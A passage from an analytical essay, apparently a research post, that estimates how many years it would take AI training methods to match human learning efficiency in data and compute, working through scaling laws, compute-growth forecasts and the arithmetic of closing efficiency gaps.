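*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. Dreamer 4 learned to predict the game from video, only a small part of which had to include the player's actions, and then practised inside its own predictions. It used 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI program that learned from recordings. However, obtaining a diamond is a lower standard than obtaining one as reliably as an experienced player does.

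The Atari rate may be too high for learning from recordings. Part of the progress on Atari came from better exploration, meaning better choices of what to try next, and Dorner points out that this can't help a program whose data is fixed. It also can't help a language model trained on a fixed collection of text.

### Paying for data with compute

Most of these methods save data by using more compute. A rough calculation shows how much more. By the Stanford team's rule of thumb, each of their five 1.4-billion-parameter models would make 16 passes over the 200 million tokens. Using C ≈ 6ND, the ensemble takes

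5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

To reach the same loss, the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text, or 750 million tokens. If it kept its best settings of 600 million parameters and four passes, it would take about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one-twelfth of the compute the ensemble uses.

The Slowrun's latest result took 960 passes over 100 million tokens, or 96 billion tokens in total, while the reference recipe would need one pass over about 1.3 billion. The Slowrun result would therefore take about 74 times as much compute even if the reference model were just as large.

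Similarly, in reinforcement learning, researchers retuned Rainbow, an Atari program from 2017, so that it needed less than a tenth as much experience. The main change was to update the network more often for each step of play. This took up to 32 times as much compute per step and, with fewer steps, about three times as much in total.

| Method | Data needed | Compute needed for the same ability |
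|---|---|---|
| Five-model ensemble | 3.75 times less | about 12 times more |
| q0, 960 passes | 12.9 times less | at least 70 times more |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | about 3 to 3.5 times less | more, by an unreported factor |
| Rainbow, retuned | over 10 times less | up to about 3 times more |
| Slowrun's one-hour track, February to April 2026 | about 2.3 times less | about the same |
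| Cellular automata | up to 1.6 times less | up to 1.6 times less |

If AI needs 1,000 times as much data and 1,000 times as much compute as a person, a method that saves as much data and increases compute by as much as q0 would shrink the data gap to about 78-fold but widen the compute gap to about 74,000-fold. Such a method helps a developer who is short of text. Only methods like cellular-automata training narrow both gaps, and their gains are still small. Closing a 1,000-fold gap would take about 15 independent improvements of 1.6 times each.

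*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), which also begins with synthetic data, leaves the compute for that first stage out of one of its comparisons, on the grounds that many later models can start from the same saved model. That makes sense for a company's budget, but an estimate of the compute gap should count the first stage at least once.

The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency predicts that this trade will continue, and that most methods that could plausibly close the data gap would need more compute, both to train and to run, than the leading models now use.

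When comparing programs with people, Byrnes counts self-play, repeated passes over text and EfficientZero's imagined games as data. By this count, the 960-pass model has read 96 billion tokens, and its apparent saving in data disappears.

### Why a burst of gains is not a yearly rate

Data efficiency in the Slowrun rose from 2.4 to 10 in three weeks, then by only another 29% by June. The initial pace could not have lasted a year, because data efficiency would have improved about 60 billion-fold and a model could have learned English from less than one word.

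A burst of progress like this is normal when people start working on a neglected problem. Developers had more text than they could use, so they set weight decay and the number of passes to suit plentiful data. The first researchers to treat text as scarce could make several easy gains at once, but correcting a badly chosen setting produces a gain only once.

Later gains take more compute. Kim and colleagues found that the part of the loss an ensemble can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds nearly the same relationship. Going from one model to two removes half of that loss. Going from eight to sixteen also doubles the compute, but removes only another sixteenth of the original amount.

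Dorner describes the same pattern in games. The tenfold gain from retuning Rainbow came more from new attention to small amounts of data than from new ideas. Progress can also stall, as it did on Atari for most of 2016. A trend measured over a short period can lead to absurd forecasts. On one simulated walking task, extending the trend implied that within six and a half years a program would learn to walk from a single step of experience.

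BabyLM, a yearly contest run since 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child might encounter by early adolescence. Because the amount of data is fixed, the contest should give a better estimate of the rate of progress, but it ranks entries by score, and converting a higher score into a saving in data requires knowing how scores rise with more text. The organisers of the 2024 round also found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from using more compute.

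Converting a data advantage into years of progress for language therefore requires a borrowed rate. The low case is about 1.1 times a year, from Patel and Han's recipes, which were not designed to save data. A reasonable high case is the Atari rate of 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. Atari researchers had a reason to save experience and kept finding ways to do it for several years, though often by using more compute. Language developers may now have a similar reason, because their compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. The Slowrun's one-hour track could eventually provide a proper rate, since it holds both data and compute nearly fixed, but its records up to April cover only two months.

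## Deciding how much growth in training compute to count

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, faster than the central estimates of progress at the frontier. Whether to include that growth depends on what the number of years is meant to predict. More compute can bring an AI to human ability even if it learns inefficiently, but it doesn't make the learning more efficient, so it doesn't bring the AI closer to parity in compute.

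### Matching ability and reaching parity

Let F again be the compute of the largest training run, K the compute that current methods would need to reach human ability, and H the compute of a human lifetime. Larger training runs raise F, and better methods lower K. An AI matches human ability when F reaches K, and reaches parity in compute when K falls to H.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (F). Suppose K is 10^28 FLOP and H is 10^24. The shortfall in ability, K/F, is then a factor of 20, while the efficiency gap, K/H, is 10,000. If methods improve threefold a year and training runs grow fivefold, the shortfall shrinks 15-fold a year and disappears in a little over a year. The efficiency gap shrinks only threefold a year and takes more than eight years to close.

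A company can profit from ability without parity. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Under that plan, ability would come before parity.

Some forecasts need only part of the growth in compute. For example, a forecast of when a university could afford to train a human-level model should include growth from falling compute prices but leave out growth from the largest companies' rising budgets.

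| What the years should predict | Growth in compute to count |
|---|---|
| When some developer's model matches human ability | All of it, now about 5 times a year |
| When a fixed budget is enough to match human ability | Price-performance only, about 1.5 times a year |
| When AI reaches parity in compute | None |
| When AI reaches parity in data | No yearly rate, but a limited saving from larger models |

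### Current growth and its components

The usual estimate in 2025 was that training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that training compute would grow more slowly in the future, by about 3.5 times a year. He multiplied growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in compute per dollar (1.35 times a year). He also noted that few companies had kept in use a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4, and that training runs couldn't keep getting longer.

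Both of his inputs now look low. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year, which multiply to give 5.2 times a year for training compute. The estimate for performance per dollar has a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 and covers only 2023 to 2025, when most of the gain came from one new generation of Nvidia chips. But the rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year over nine years.

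The same growth can also be split into physical components. For leading models since about 2018, Epoch AI estimates:

| Component | Times a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | about 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 | about a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | about a quarter |

These multiply to about 3.6, less than the measured total of 4.17, because some models lack data on one or more components. The two splits should be kept separate. A longer run usually costs more because it occupies the chips for longer, so multiplying growth in cost by growth in run length would count the extra time twice.

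Run length will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI estimates that runs have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that, for economic reasons, they shouldn't last longer than about nine months. A simple model shows why. Imagine a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives a longer run, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years produces effective compute proportional to

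T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40. The best run length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training runs stop getting longer, growth of 5 times a year falls to 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches nearly the same figure by comparing training systems. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 chips, while a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. The Abilene site would have about 160 times the computing speed, which works out to growth of 3.55 times a year over the four years. Much of the difference between Greenblatt's 3.5 and Epoch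 AI's 5 may therefore come from run length. A reasonable assumption is growth of 5 times a year until about 2027 and 3.5 times a year after that, for as long as spending keeps growing.

### When spending stops growing

If developers stopped raising their budgets and lengthening their training runs, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. Growth would fall from 0.70 orders of magnitude a year to 0.17, so a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of a year and a half. Even that rate might not last, because chip designers pay for research out of their sales.

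Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually, because companies would keep most of their old chips while buying new ones. For example, purchases of computing power might have been growing 2.5-fold a year when spending froze. If price-performance kept improving 1.49-fold a year and no chips were retired, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A developer could use this growth to train larger models for several years after budgets stopped rising.

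Forecasts of the slowdown mostly fall between 2028 and 2030, for different reasons. Greenblatt expected it by about 2029 because of limits on investment or chip factories. He estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of factory capacity, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before the industry needs new factories.

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If two companies with a 20% share kept growing that much faster than the world, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps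 $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Construction times may also slow growth. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, while building an advanced chip factory takes four to five years. Investors want to see returns at each stage before paying for the next, so these delays accumulate. On this estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Developers could delay the slowdown in training compute by another year or two if they used a larger share of their chips for training runs.

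Spending shows few signs of slowing so far. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though these totals include the cost of serving customers. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this growth is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips.

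Plans for individual sites suggest somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest site in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and the largest planned for January 2028 would have that of 3.7 million, which is growth of only about 2.2-fold a year. However, companies could announce larger sites or spread one training run across several.

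*Trends in AI* is more optimistic and says that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. OpenAI's projection, as Whitfill and colleagues reconstruct it, stays close to the historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. In their model, this slowdown means that AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is long partly because they assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so algorithmic progress slows too.

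An estimate of the years needed to match the brain's ability should therefore use today's growth rate in training compute only for the first few years. If the estimate is ten years, most of that time probably comes after the slowdown.

### How far a larger model can replace data

More training compute can't bring AI to parity with the brain in compute, but it can narrow the gap in data by making it possible to train a larger model. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a larger model can reduce the data needed only up to a limit.

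S is the size penalty, A/N^α, and P is the data penalty, B/D^β. At the compute-optimal split, raising N by 1% and cutting D by 1% leaves both compute and loss unchanged. Raising N lowers S by α per cent, and cutting D raises P by β per cent. These changes must cancel, so αS = βP, and S = (β/α)P.

An infinitely large model can let its data penalty rise from P to P + S, so the largest possible saving in data is

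(1 + S/P)^(1/β) = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this gives the factor of 8.5 that Patel rounds to ten.

The original fit of these constants contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the training runs from the colours of points on a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original team had also averaged errors where it should have summed them, which made its fitting program stop too early. The corrected values are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

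Under the corrected formula, the optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Their own formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the original advice on model size is still sound. The correction lowers the limit on the data saving only slightly, to 7.1.

The starting point matters much more than the constants. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal. Take a model with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal data. Its training compute is the same, but S is larger by 10^α and P is smaller by 10^β. The limit becomes

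(1 + (β/α) × 10^(α+β))^(1/β)

which is about 204 with the rounded constants:

| Constants | Limit from the compute-optimal split | Limit from a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 8.5 | 204 |
| Original, unrounded | 8.5 | 202 |
| Corrected | 7.1 | 163 |

Most of this larger saving doesn't require an enormous model. With the rounded constants, a compute-optimal model could reach the small model's loss with about 24 times less data and a fifth of the training compute. Making that model infinitely large would reduce the data needed by another factor of 8.5, for a total factor of 204.

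The Llama 3.1 models show that this range is realistic. Meta trained versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the limit is about 166 for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one. Patel's claim that different constants wouldn't change the result is right for a compute-optimal model, but his factor of ten is far too low for a small model trained on a lot of text.

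A limit at infinite size is an extreme extrapolation, because the formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula also predicts only loss, which is a rough guide to ability. Uncertainty in the constants matters less, since moving the corrected β up or down by one standard error changes the limit only to 6.9 or 7.4.

The most important assumption is that the two penalties add, so more parameters help equally however much data there is. *Skaling* (2026) compares this formula with one in which parameters and data interact. In one large set of training runs, the new formula's error was about a third of the additive formula's when predicting models larger than those used in the fit, and less than half when predicting longer training. It wasn't better in every test, but the results are a good reason to doubt the exact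 limit.

A simple example shows how much the form of the equation matters. Suppose that the two terms are added and the sum is then raised to a power γ:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^γ

If aγ and bγ equal the old α and β, the limit from the compute-optimal split becomes 8.5^γ. That is about 3 when γ = 1/2 and more than 8.5 when γ is above 1. Both versions could fit small models fairly well but give different predictions for an enormous one.

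Getting close to the limit also takes a lot of compute. With the corrected constants, a model ten times larger than optimal needs 3.5 times less data but 2.9 times as much training compute. A model a thousand times larger than optimal needs 6.3 times less data but about 160 times as much compute. Using a larger model therefore narrows the data gap but widens the compute gap, as do ensembles and repeated passes over the same text.

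### The argument from brain size

Evolution gives us reason to think that the brain's size explains much of its data efficiency. A person can take in only so much data in a lifetime, but evolution could give the brain more synapses, though they would use more energy. It therefore makes sense for a brain to have many connections and learn from little data, whereas a company with plentiful text and expensive computing has reason to train a smaller model on more data.

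The scaling law supports a modest version of this argument. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger than a leading model, based on Patel's figures of 100 trillion synapses and 5 trillion parameters. Making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 4. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal amount of training data is 100 trillion tokens. This falls within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions, so the smaller limit is probably the relevant one for leading models.

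Putting the brain's figures into the corrected formula also tests the argument. A model with 100 trillion parameters that read a young person's 200 million tokens once would have a loss of about 3.7, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. A model with about 50 million parameters could reach the same 3.7 loss after reading 1.4 billion tokens. The brain's figures are far outside the range of the fit in both directions, but the result is so poor that size alone is unlikely to explain human learning.

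Model size explains more of the data gap when the comparison is with a small model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, an increase to 100 trillion parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 150. If the gap measured from such a model were 10,000-fold, size could account for about two of the four orders of magnitude. But much of that saving comes only from undoing the developer's choice to train a small model on so much text. A gap measured from the least data that current methods need is already smaller by this amount, so the conversion shouldn't subtract it again.

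Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Byrnes accepts that the brain-size explanation is consistent but thinks it is wrong, partly because the brain's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers and people keep learning throughout life. Patel's objection, based on the scaling law, is stronger because it doesn't depend on explaining how the brain works.

### Counting each gain once

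Combining growth in compute with algorithmic progress risks double counting, which Byrnes suspects in Amodei's figure. Utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that a training run uses, rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates. Growth in training compute already includes this rise, but Greenblatt lists utilisation among algorithmic improvements. Counting it in both places would overstate combined progress by a factor of about 2.6 over ten years.

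Lower-precision arithmetic can cause a larger error. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest runs of 2024 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, or about twice as many at 8 bits. Counting a switch to 8 bits in both places would therefore add an extra factor of two in a single step.

Epoch AI's price-performance figure avoids this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. It also uses the chips' maximum speeds, so it leaves out utilisation. Someone who estimates compute growth from spending and this figure therefore has to add gains from utilisation and lower precision, but only once.

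Prices combine even more kinds of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. That fall already includes the effect of cheaper computing, so multiplying it by 1.49 would count that effect twice. Similarly, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects other improvements, which can include better software.

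Post-training can cause the same mistake. OpenAI said its o3 model used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1. Combining a rate of progress based only on pre-training compute with growth in total training compute would count this extra reinforcement learning twice. Greenblatt would also keep large purchases of training data and hand-built practice tasks separate from algorithmic progress, because a company can buy more of them without discovering a better training method.

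## Calculating the years, with worked examples

The number of years needed to close an efficiency gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate of progress. The answer is meaningful only if the gap and the rate measure the same resource.

### The formula

Suppose the gap today is G and better methods shrink it by a factor of r every year. After t years it is G/r^t, and it has closed when that equals 1:

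G/r^t = 1, so r^t = G

t = log G / log r

Logarithms to any base give the same answer. In base 10, log G is the gap in orders of magnitude and log r is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Epoch AI also reports its trends in orders of magnitude, giving the fivefold yearly growth in training compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

The formula gives years at trend, the time a gap would take to close if the yearly rate simply continued:

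| Gap | 1.57 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.4 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The rate of 1.57 comes from small controlled experiments, and the other three come from released models. Each extra factor of 10 in the gap adds the same number of years, so a 10,000-fold gap takes twice as long to close as a 100-fold gap.

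Some sources give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten halvings. At the 8.4 months per halving that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, closing the gap would take 84 months, or seven years. Their estimate is equivalent to a yearly factor of about 2.7, and rounding that up to 3 shortens the time to 6.3 years.

The same arithmetic appears in policy work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an algorithmic progress rate of 3 times a year to estimate that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. The formula gives 2.1 years for that tenfold fall. If chips also deliver 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, and a tenfold fall takes 1.7 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that fivefold yearly growth until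 2030 would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger, and the formula gives log 3,000 / log 5, or about five years, for that increase.

The formula can also convert the gain from a single invention into years. At a rate of progress of 2.7 times a year, the transformer's 7-fold gain equals nearly two years. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for that gain, 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, equals 1.2 to 3.9 years.

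### A 1,000-fold compute gap

Suppose that current methods would need 10^27 FLOP to train a model as able as a top human expert, and that the expert's own lifetime of learning took 10^24. Both figures refer to the same ability, so their ratio of 1,000 is a true efficiency gap. At 3 times a year it shrinks as follows:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1,000 | 333 | 111 | 37 | 12 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

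The gap closes after 3/0.477 ≈ 6.3 years. A developer could then train the expert-level model with less than twice the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

The 3-fold rate covers only pre-training. For post-training, Epoch AI lists Anthropic's informal estimate, also 3-fold a year, which the company gave without reasoning. If the two kinds of progress multiply, the combined rate is 9-fold a year and the gap closes in 3.1 years, close to the answer from Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year.

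At the central range of 3- to 10-fold improvement a year, closing the gap therefore takes roughly three to six years. At 1.57-fold a year, it takes 15.3 years. At the rates for methods alone, 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, it takes 15 to 38 years.

### Forethought's 100,000-fold gap

Forethought compared a human lifetime of 10^24 FLOP with an assumed future model trained on 10^29 FLOP. This gap of five orders of magnitude would take 25.5 years to close if it shrinks by a factor of 1.57 each year, 10.5 years at a factor of 3, and five years at a factor of 10.

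These answers assume the model is exactly as able as a person. If methods from the same date could reach human ability with only 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be a factor of 1,000, and the answer for progress of 3 times a year would fall to 6.3 years.

The figure for a human lifetime matters just as much. With Sohl-Dickstein's 10^27 FLOP in place of Forethought's 10^24, the gap is only 100-fold:

| Compute of a human lifetime | Gap | 1.57 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
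|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 | 25.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The count of years also has to start from the right date. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold yearly growth, runs would reach 10^29 FLOP about 3.3 years later, in late 2028. If the gap describes the methods of that time, 10.5 years of progress would end in about 2039. Starting from today would count some progress twice, because methods will already have improved by the time anyone trains a model with 10^29 FLOP.

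Forethought estimates that improvements beyond the brain could add a further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Including them would raise the answer, with progress of 3x a year, from 10.5 years to between 19 and 31, but that would be the time to reach Forethought's estimate of the physical limit.

### A 1,000-fold data gap

A developer can narrow a data gap by using more compute. If the tenfold data saving that Q Labs achieved with an ensemble also holds for the far larger datasets of leading models, it would reduce a 1,000-fold gap to 100-fold.

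Better methods have to close the rest, and nobody has established a yearly rate for language. The answer is therefore conditional:

| If data efficiency improves by | The remaining 100-fold gap takes |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times a year | 48 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 11 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 5 years |
| 3 times a year | 4 years |

I give most weight to the middle of this table, which is close to the range for Atari games. The calculation also assumes that later improvements multiply the tenfold saving. Some may overlap with it, since an ensemble could add less if a new method already makes a single model learn more from each page.

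The tenfold saving takes more compute, perhaps 70 times as much, which is roughly what a later Slowrun record needed. If a developer's largest run already uses all its available compute, and that compute grows fivefold a year, the developer would have to wait 2.6 years before it could achieve the saving at the same scale. This wait overlaps with the search for better methods, so it adds nothing to an answer of 11 years.

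The extra compute lengthens the time to parity in compute. If progress is 3-fold a year, widening a 1,000-fold gap by the same factor of 70 raises that time from 6.3 years to 10.2. If the data estimate includes savings from ensembles, a compute estimate on the same timeline has to include the compute those ensembles use.

### Matching human ability

For a forecast of when some developer's model will match human ability, growth in training compute counts as well. If training runs grow by a factor of g each year, the shortfall in ability, K/F, shrinks by a factor of r × g, so

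t = log(K/F) / (log r + log g)

If methods improve 3-fold and training runs grow 4.5-fold each year, the shortfall shrinks 13.5-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold shortfall takes 2.7 years to close. This result changes little with the growth rate of training runs. Epoch AI's current estimate of 5-fold a year gives 2.6 years, and slower growth of 3.5-fold gives 2.9 years.

This is less than half of the 6.3 years needed to close a 1,000-fold efficiency gap, because a model can match a person's ability by using more compute, without matching the person's efficiency. Suppose that the largest run today uses exactly as much compute as a human lifetime, so that the shortfall in ability and the efficiency gap are both 1,000-fold. After 2.7 years, methods have improved about 18-fold and training runs have grown about 54-fold, which together make up the 1,000-fold shortfall, and the largest model matches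 a person. But its training still used 54 times as much compute as a human lifetime. If methods keep improving 3-fold a year, closing that remaining efficiency gap takes another 3.6 years.

Larger training runs closed more than half of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, but none of the efficiency gap. The 2.7-year figure is more useful for someone preparing for human-level AI, while the 6.3-year figure is more relevant to how cheaply developers could train such systems.

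### How much each input matters

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, even a large error in the gap has a limited effect on the answer. Doubling the gap adds log 2 / log r years, which is 0.6 years if r is 3 times a year and 1.5 years if r is 1.57. A tenfold error in the gap shifts the answer by 2.1 years if r is 3.

An error in the rate multiplies the answer by the same factor whatever the size of the gap. Moving from 3 to 1.57 times a year, for example, multiplies it by log 3 / log 1.57, or about 2.4. Lowering the rate also changes the answer more than raising it by the same factor. For a 1,000-fold gap, doubling the rate from 3 to 6 subtracts 2.4 years, but halving it to 1.5 adds nearly 11.

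The number of years grows without limit as the yearly improvement factor r approaches 1, where log r is zero and the gap never closes. This can happen with real data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives two rates for the same models, 63% a year (r = 1.63) when they are compared with LSTMs and zero (r = 1) when they are compared with dense transformers. A 1,000-fold gap closes in 14 years at the first rate and never closes at the second.

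The scale of the experiments makes a similar difference within that study. Its revised rate at the 2023 frontier is 2.1 times a year, which gives 9.4 years. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year, which gives 25 years.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known "biological anchors" model, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI partly from the brain, originally gave a median arrival date of around 2050. Epoch AI cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra assumed too slow a rate of software progress.

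For an estimated 1,000-fold compute gap, reasonable ranges are 100-fold to 10,000-fold for the gap and 1.57 to 10 times a year for the rate of progress. The smallest gap with the fastest rate gives 2.0 years, and the largest gap with the slowest rate gives 20.4 years. This range overstates the likely spread, since both inputs would have to be extreme at once.

A better method treats each range as an 80% interval of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and assumes that the errors in the two inputs are independent. The gap has closed by year t if log G is less than t × log r, so the chance of this follows from the two curves without any simulation. The results are:

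| Range for the gap | Range for the yearly rate | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1.57 to 10 | 5.0 years | 2.6 to 15.7 years |
| 100 to 10,000 | 2 to 50 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.0 years | 1.5 to 10.2 years |

Most of this spread comes from the rate. With the gap fixed at 1,000, rates from 10 down to 1.57 give 3.0 to 15.3 years, while with the rate fixed at 4, gaps from 100 to 10,000 give only 3.3 to 6.6 years. A better measurement of frontier progress would therefore narrow the forecast more than a better count of the brain's operations, at least while the gap is uncertain by only two orders of magnitude.

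A comparison of two models supports the middle of these ranges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had several years earlier, but it scores much higher on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 4 to 10 years.

Averaging several rates before converting them to years gives an answer that is too short. If rates of 1.57x and 10x a year are equally likely, the conversion gives either 15.3 or 3.0 years, an average of 9.2. Averaging the rates first gives about 5.8x a year, which converts to 3.9 years, close to the result for the fast rate alone.

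### Common errors

A data gap can't be divided directly by a compute rate, because the gap is measured in words and the rate in FLOP. Writing the unit beside each number makes this mistake easier to catch. For example, dividing a 1,000-fold data gap by a compute rate of 3 times a year gives 6.3 years, which is too short. If better methods save data as well as compute, a threefold saving in compute reduces the text needed by a factor of only √3 at the compute-optimal split. Since log √3 is half of log 3, closing the gap takes twice as long, or 12.6 years.

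Similar rates can measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, which would close a 1,000-fold gap in 6.6, 5.0 and 6.2 years. The first two describe the cost of training a model and the third describes the cost of running one, so the third doesn't confirm the first two. Byrnes attributes the third mainly to small models that learn from improving large ones.

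**Using a catch-up rate for the frontier.** Scher's rates for MIRI, 16 to 60 times a year, would close a 1,000-fold gap in 1.7 to 2.5 years. They work well for catch-up, meaning the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. At Scher's average of 57 times a year, an 11-fold saving between two Qwen models should take 7.1 months, and it took about 7.5. Even the critic who called the method unreliable forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold over the year to September 2026.

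A reader can recognise this error by checking which models were used to calculate the rate. If each one reaches a level that an earlier model had already reached, the rate describes progress among followers. A very wide range of estimates is another warning sign. When Ho and colleagues tried the same approach in 2025, they found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold and called the method "quite unreliable". For a 1,000-fold gap, that range translates to between 14 months and ten years.

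**Using a gap that moves with the frontier.** Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much compute as Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. If methods become three times as efficient each year, closing that gap takes 5.7 years. If the largest run a year later is five times bigger, the ratio is 2,500 and closing the gap takes 7.1 years from then. The expected date is now about two and a half years later, even though methods improved threefold in the meantime. For a fixed ability and a steady rate of progress, an estimate made a year later should be one year shorter, so a date that keeps receding is a sign that the gap is growing with the size of training runs.

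**Counting the same gain twice.** Counting a yearly 1.3-fold saving from lower-precision chips as both better hardware and better algorithms raises the combined rate for matching human ability from 13.5-fold to 17.6-fold a year. The estimate falls only from 2.7 to 2.4 years, so the error is easy to miss.

Multiplying the gains from separate inventions can overstate the years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues' individual tests imply a combined gain of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a 21.7-fold gain equals 2.8 years of progress and a 7.9-fold gain equals 1.9.

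Compounding the rate over a past period makes this kind of error easier to spot. Byrnes thinks even a generous reading of Amodei's estimate, with slower progress in earlier years, implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. That is five times the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over the same length of time, and that fall includes the effect of cheaper hardware. GPT-2 is a small model, so larger ones may have gained more, but anyone using the higher rate should explain where the extra progress came from.

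## Correcting for a rate that speeds up or slows down

Years at trend equal calendar years only if progress keeps its past pace. That pace depended on inputs that were growing quickly, as AI companies hired more researchers, gave them more computing power for experiments and trained larger models. The same progress could take far less time if AI systems take over much of the research, or far more if hiring or spending slows.

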